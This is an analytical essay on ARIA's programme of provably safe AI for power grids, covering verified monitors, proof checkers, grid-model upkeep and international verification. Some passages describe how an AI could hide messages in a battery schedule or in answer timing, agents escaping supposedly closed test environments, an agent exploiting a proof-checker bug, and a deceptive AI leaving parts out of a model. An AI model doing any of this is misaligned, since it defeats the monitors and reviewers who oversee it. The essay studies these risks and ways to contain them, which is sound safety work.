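HACMS dealt with unverified software by isolating it, but a grid operator can't isolate an inverter so completely. seL4 can stop a faulty program from changing another program's memory, and a limiter can stop an inverter from exporting too much power. But if the inverter disconnects, the loss affects every other plant on the grid. A verifier therefore needs a reliable statement of when the inverter will keep running.

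The manufacturer could provide that statement without revealing its code. Ammann mentions *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a claim is true without disclosing the information behind it. For example, a manufacturer might prove that its software never disconnects the inverter while the measured voltage stays between 90% and 110% of normal. Ammann says adapting such methods to this purpose needs more research. The proof would cover only the software, so the operator would still need to know which version and settings the plant uses, and whether its voltage sensor works.

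Even when companies share data, their models may be incompatible. Planning software often represents a substation as one or two nodes, while control-room software may list every switch. Two companies can use different names for the same line, or express the same setting in different units. Engineers have to translate between these models, and each translation can introduce an error that no proof about the finished model would detect.

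The theoretical part of ARIA's programme aims to solve this with a common mathematical language that can represent many kinds of model. Ammann compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, on which most business databases still rely. A common language would let software detect incompatible units or missing connections, but not determine which of two compatible values was correct.

### Keeping a model up to date

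A detailed grid model starts going out of date as soon as engineers finish it. A grid with 2,000 plants that each change their software or settings once every two years would have 1,000 changes a year, or almost three a day. If every change required a full day of verification for the whole grid, the proof would always be out of date.

Engineers can avoid much of this work by checking only what has changed. Facebook does something similar with INFER, a tool that looks for certain programming errors. Fisher and colleagues report that INFER took four hours to analyse all the code of Facebook's mobile apps, but less than ten minutes to check a single change. The properties it checks are quite weak, and ARIA's programme aims to achieve the same for much stronger proofs, with a database that accepts a change only if the required proof comes with it.

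For a grid, this would work best with the contracts between regions or plants described earlier. If the owner of a solar plant updates its software and the plant still meets its contract, nobody has to verify the rest of the grid again. If the update breaks the contract, engineers have to find out which other proofs relied on that contract. In either case, the owner has to report the change, and someone has to confirm that the new model matches the plant.

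Maintaining a detailed model also costs money. If the model of a 50 MW battery takes up half of one engineer's time, at a cost of £50,000 a year, the AI would have to increase the battery's earnings by £1,000 per megawatt each year to cover it. An owner with 20 identical batteries could spread much of that cost across them, but the owner of a single unusual site would have to recover all of it from that site.

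The figures look better for a whole country. Even 200 engineers at £100,000 each would cost only £20 million a year, and a 10% cut in British balancing costs, as estimated by Dalrymple, would save £300 million. But the savings would go mainly to electricity customers, while thousands of plant owners would have to keep their records accurate and pay for tests. Without rules or payments, those owners have little reason to do more than the minimum. ARIA has a similar problem with its own tools, and Ammann asks who will maintain them after the programme ends.

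### Shared models and single sites

Britain has tried to make it easier to combine data from different companies. In 2021 the grid operator announced the Virtual Energy System, which was meant to connect digital twins of the whole energy system. By 2025, much of the work was on the more basic task of building shared infrastructure for companies to find and exchange data under common rules, with NESO as interim coordinator. This infrastructure could remove some obstacles to a national model, but it does not provide a model with known error limits or correct inaccurate plant data.

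Synthetic grids avoid the confidentiality problem. Researchers at Texas A&M University have published invented networks with realistic numbers of power stations, lines and customers, including one of 2,000 nodes that covers the area of Texas and one of 70,000 nodes for the eastern United States. Anyone can use them to compare verifiers or test an AI that repairs models. But because the equipment doesn't exist, nobody can measure how far a synthetic grid differs from a real one. Researchers can use these grids to test whether a verification method is fast enough, but not whether its guarantees would hold on the actual Texas grid.

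The US Department of Energy is paying for AI grid tools through its Genesis Mission. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the tools are for managing grid operations, supporting operators in real time and speeding up interconnection studies, in which engineers simulate a new plant or large customer before connecting it. Faster studies could give engineers time to test each plant's model under more faults. They could also let operators connect more plants with the same quality of data, so a shorter waiting list would not be evidence of better models.

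The owner of one battery or server hall can install its own meters, record a full year of operation and require suppliers to disclose the settings it needs, all without a national programme. During that year, two or three specialists could verify a 2,000-line monitor even at seL4's rate, and AI would probably shorten their work. A limited trial within about two years is therefore plausible if the guarantee covers only stored energy or average air temperature. A guarantee for a national grid after a major fault would depend on thousands of owners and manufacturers supplying information that many of them do not provide today, so faster proof writing alone would not make it achievable soon.

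## What a verified controller would show about AI safety

If engineers verified a data centre's AI cooling controller against a model with well-supported error limits, and the controller then ran for years without overheating a server, that would be good evidence that the method works for one kind of site. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI hope for much more. They think verified infrastructure would be harder to attack, that society could use powerful AI safely by checking everything it produces, and that proofs would help rivals trust each other's AI systems.

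### Infrastructure that is harder to attack

Power grids and water systems now use the internet for connections that once ran on dedicated wires. Dalrymple told ARIA that hardening such systems is part of protecting the public from AI. Ammann expects secure infrastructure to limit the harm from hostile people and from AI systems that have escaped human control. A verified monitor would help, because an attacker who took over a battery's AI controller could still send the battery only commands the monitor accepts.

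But a proof about stored energy doesn't cover attacks that bypass the AI controller. The battery's manufacturer may be able to update its software remotely, and a technician may be able to plug in a laptop. An attacker could use either route to replace the monitor, or could persuade an engineer to switch it off.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain why defence is harder than attack. (The symbols in the title stand for claims about every case and claims about at least one case.) Let $\text{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that program $P$, given input $x$, breaks its safety requirement within $s$ steps. The defender needs the first of these statements to be true, and the attacker needs the second:

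$$\forall x\,\forall s\ \neg\text{Viol}(P,x,s) \qquad\qquad \exists x\,\exists s\ \text{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

One successful attack is enough to prove the second statement, but failed attacks can't prove the first, however many there are. A monitor helps only if every route to the equipment passes through it, so someone has to check the list of routes against the actual site. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems from environments their developers had assumed were closed, which shows how easily a route can be left off such a list.

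ARIA now asks for security proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team attacks each finished system. This is a sensible way to secure software, but risks from suppliers and staff need other safeguards, such as requiring two people to approve every update.

The benefit also depends on how many sites have this protection. If a grid has 100 batteries of 50 MW, an attacker who makes 28 of them stop exporting at once can remove 1,400 MW of supply. Owners would have to secure 73 batteries before fewer than 28 remained vulnerable. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that cyber defence will take years to catch up with AI threats. A verified controller would therefore protect its owner long before enough sites had one to make much difference to the grid.

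Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security and accepts that it can be part of an AI safety agenda, but he doesn't think it is really one in itself. Another participant in the discussion of Ammann's reply to her critics objected that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. A thief could use a stolen model without its developer's safeguards. Data centres hold these models, so their security matters for AI safety, but a verified cooling controller would protect the servers from heat and would not prevent theft.

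### Using powerful AI only through checked outputs

Dalrymple's original plan was to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. The AI would propose an action or design a controller, and the gatekeeper would allow it only if there was a proof that the action or controller met the specification. ARIA hoped to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer AI to customers than a general-purpose chat interface.

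*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which might be a few hundred lines long, and not the AI or its proofs. The paper also argues that proving properties that are easy to specify could make AI much safer, even before researchers define "harm". A verified battery controller would support that argument.

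A proof that an AI's output is safe for a battery doesn't rule out other uses of that output, such as carrying a hidden message. Suppose an AI sets a battery's power for each quarter-hour of the next day, in steps of 1 MW from 50 MW of import to 50 MW of export. It has 101 choices for each of 96 periods, enough to encode about 639 bits, or 80 characters of text. Many of those schedules would break the battery's energy limit, but the AI could still hide a shorter message in its choice among the safe ones, and another AI with access to the schedule could read it.

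Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. For example, the gatekeeper could accept only the cheapest safe schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The AI could then either give that schedule or decline to answer, so each request would reveal at most one bit. The operator would also have to release answers at fixed times, because the AI could otherwise send information by varying its delay. However, proving that a schedule is the cheapest is usually much harder than proving that it is safe. Ammann would also accept a weaker limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry.

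Most uses of AI don't fit this arrangement, because Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every effect that matters to the specification. The effects of a conversation depend on what the person believes and does afterwards, and nobody can put useful limits on that. Software is a mixed case, because a developer can state exactly what a sorting program must do, but a request to "make the website easier to use" has no precise specification. An AI agent working on that request may also read web pages and install other people's code.

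One of Ammann's readers asked what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis set a target for interim economic benefits of more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI. If unconstrained AI were worth a hypothetical £100 billion a year to Britain, the £300 million saving on grid balancing would be 0.3% of that, and Britain would need about 17 applications of that size to reach 5%. Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up, since one set of tools could produce them all. But a country that met the target could still have most of the value of AI left to gain from unchecked uses, which companies would have a strong incentive to pursue.

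### Closed domains and frontier AI

Hatfield-Dodds finds it frustrating that advocates use closed domains to show that the method is feasible and frontier AI to show that it is important, though he acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different people.

Ammann answers by saying which AI systems the method is for. Her range starts with systems just capable enough to give criminals or terrorists substantial help in causing large-scale harm, and ends with systems that still can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The upper limit makes sense, because an AI that knew physics its engineers didn't could exploit effects missing from any model they wrote. Systems between these limits might be able to manipulate people, copy themselves to other computers or do AI research without help. Ammann thinks today's tests and training methods are probably inadequate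 for such systems. She proposes to contain them securely while still getting useful answers from them, without trying to change their goals.

This addresses how capable the AI may be, but Hatfield-Dodds objects to where people use it. The two positions are compatible if people use a dangerous AI only for tasks with a bounded model, such as scheduling batteries. The method could then be both feasible and important. But it would reduce the wider danger only if developers also kept the same AI away from conversation and open-ended software work, and a successful grid project would not make them do that.

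A grid project might not test the right kind of AI, because the neural networks that researchers have verified for power systems are tiny and none of them could look for a way around a monitor. A simplex monitor should in theory work equally well however capable the controller is, but a more capable AI is more likely to find something that the grid model leaves out. Researchers could test this by connecting a frontier model to a simulated battery site, including its computer network, and rewarding the AI for getting past a verified monitor. If it failed after a long and well-funded attempt, that would be better evidence for Ammann's position than years of safe operation by a small network. One of ARIA's new cybersecurity projects, on containing AI agents, is closer to this question than its grid pilots were.

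### Proofs between parties that do not trust each other

A company that wants to show a regulator that its AI is safe may have to reveal test results, and perhaps the model itself. Ammann argues that a proof would require less trust, because the regulator could check it independently. With zero-knowledge methods, the company could also keep the details secret. One of her examples is a proof that a computing cluster has not used more than an agreed number of operations to train an AI. In his thesis, Dalrymple imagined a worldwide system in which countries and companies checked certificates from each other's AI systems to confirm that they followed international rules.

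Kang and Kim list four conditions that such a proof depends on but can't establish:

1. The program that checks proofs accepts only valid ones.
2. The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent, meaning that it can't prove a contradiction.
3. The formal definitions express what people mean by "safe".
4. The model describes the system that is actually in use.

A proof checker can contain errors even when experts trust it. Kang and Kim report that developers recently fixed several errors in Lean's proof checker. AI helped find them, and an AI agent used one to prove a false statement, from which any other statement follows. Rivals can reduce this risk if each writes its own checker. Mathematicians rarely worry about the consistency of their usual theories, so in practice the third and fourth conditions are likely to cause more disputes.

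To define "safe", the parties have to agree on details that affect their interests. In the training example, a company might want to leave out the operations it spent on failed experiments, or on generating training data with another AI. Its proof could then be valid under its own definition even if a rival's definition put it over the limit. The parties also have to agree on the scope of the limit. If the limit is $10^{25}$ operations, a company could split a training run between two clusters that each used $6 \times 10^{24}$, then validly prove that each cluster had stayed below the limit, although the whole run exceeded it.

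*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Tracking could reveal an undeclared cluster, which a proof about a declared one could not. Proofs might still be useful alongside tracking, for example to show what the declared chips had been doing without revealing a company's code.

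The fourth condition requires evidence about the equipment. Ammann writes that a proof has value only if other parties will rely on it, and that they need good reason to believe it describes the system. Cryptographic authentication can confirm only the software, so someone still has to check the sensors, wiring and settings. Suppose a site has 100 inverters and five have the wrong settings. An inspector who checks ten at random has a 58% chance of missing all five. The inspector would need to check 45 to have at least a 95% chance of finding one, and the owner could still change the settings the next day. Kang and Kim point out that pure mathematics has no such condition, whereas in security an adversary will test it on the deployed system.

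Two neighbouring grid operators could agree that neither side's AI will change the flow through a shared cable by more than 100 MW a minute. Both can measure that flow, so each would soon notice if the other broke the agreement, even if the other's proof of compliance were wrong. A successful trial would show that proofs can help two operators cooperate when they can also measure the result. It would be much weaker evidence that governments could rely on proofs about secret AI training, which they could not both measure.

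### ARIA's new theory of impact

ARIA originally hoped that successful demonstrations would change how countries and companies compete over AI. Dalrymple's thesis models their choice as a simplified game. Each player decides whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees until the world is adequately protected against rogue AI. The outcome depends on how long that protection takes to achieve and how much economic value the restricted AI provides in the meantime.

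Dalrymple thought people expected the process to take about 30 years and provide 3% of the value of unconstrained AI. With those expectations, players would not want to cooperate. He hoped that a successful programme would change the expectations to 13 years and 6%, and that cooperation would then be rational for each player if the others cooperated too.

Most of the improvement comes from the shorter wait. If unrestricted AI is again worth £100 billion a year and restricted AI provides 3% of that value, a country would give up £2.9 trillion over 30 years, ignoring discounting. Over 13 years, it would give up £1.22 trillion if restricted AI provided 6%, and £1.26 trillion if it still provided only 3%. A verified grid controller would be some evidence about the economic value of restricted AI, but little evidence about whether the world could be ready for unrestricted AI in 13 years.

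In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on societal resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harmful uses of AI. One of ARIA's reasons for changing course was the open availability of high-risk AI. This further weakens the gatekeeper plan, because anyone who can download a model can run it without a gatekeeper.

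The 2024 plan, which was meant to defend humanity against rogue AI, already included resilience. Under the new plan, work on resilience can go ahead without an international agreement. A water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected even if no other company or country does the same. The drawback is that the new plan does less to control the most powerful AI systems themselves and focuses on limiting the damage that they or their users can do.

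Ammann describes three ways the programme could have an effect: by producing verified systems that people use, providing open-source tools for others to build on, and changing what researchers and governments believe is possible. A verified grid controller could change those beliefs even if it saved little money, since critics such as Hatfield-Dodds have asked for a working demonstration. It should persuade them that verifying a useful controller for a real site is possible, but not that the same method would work for a chatbot.

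The programme also depends on other AI safety research. Ammann says its approach doesn't require blind trust in the AI agents that help with models and proofs, but that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of her open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker would reject a false proof from a deceptive AI, but it would not detect that the AI had deliberately left a relay out of the grid model, so human reviewers would have to find the omission.
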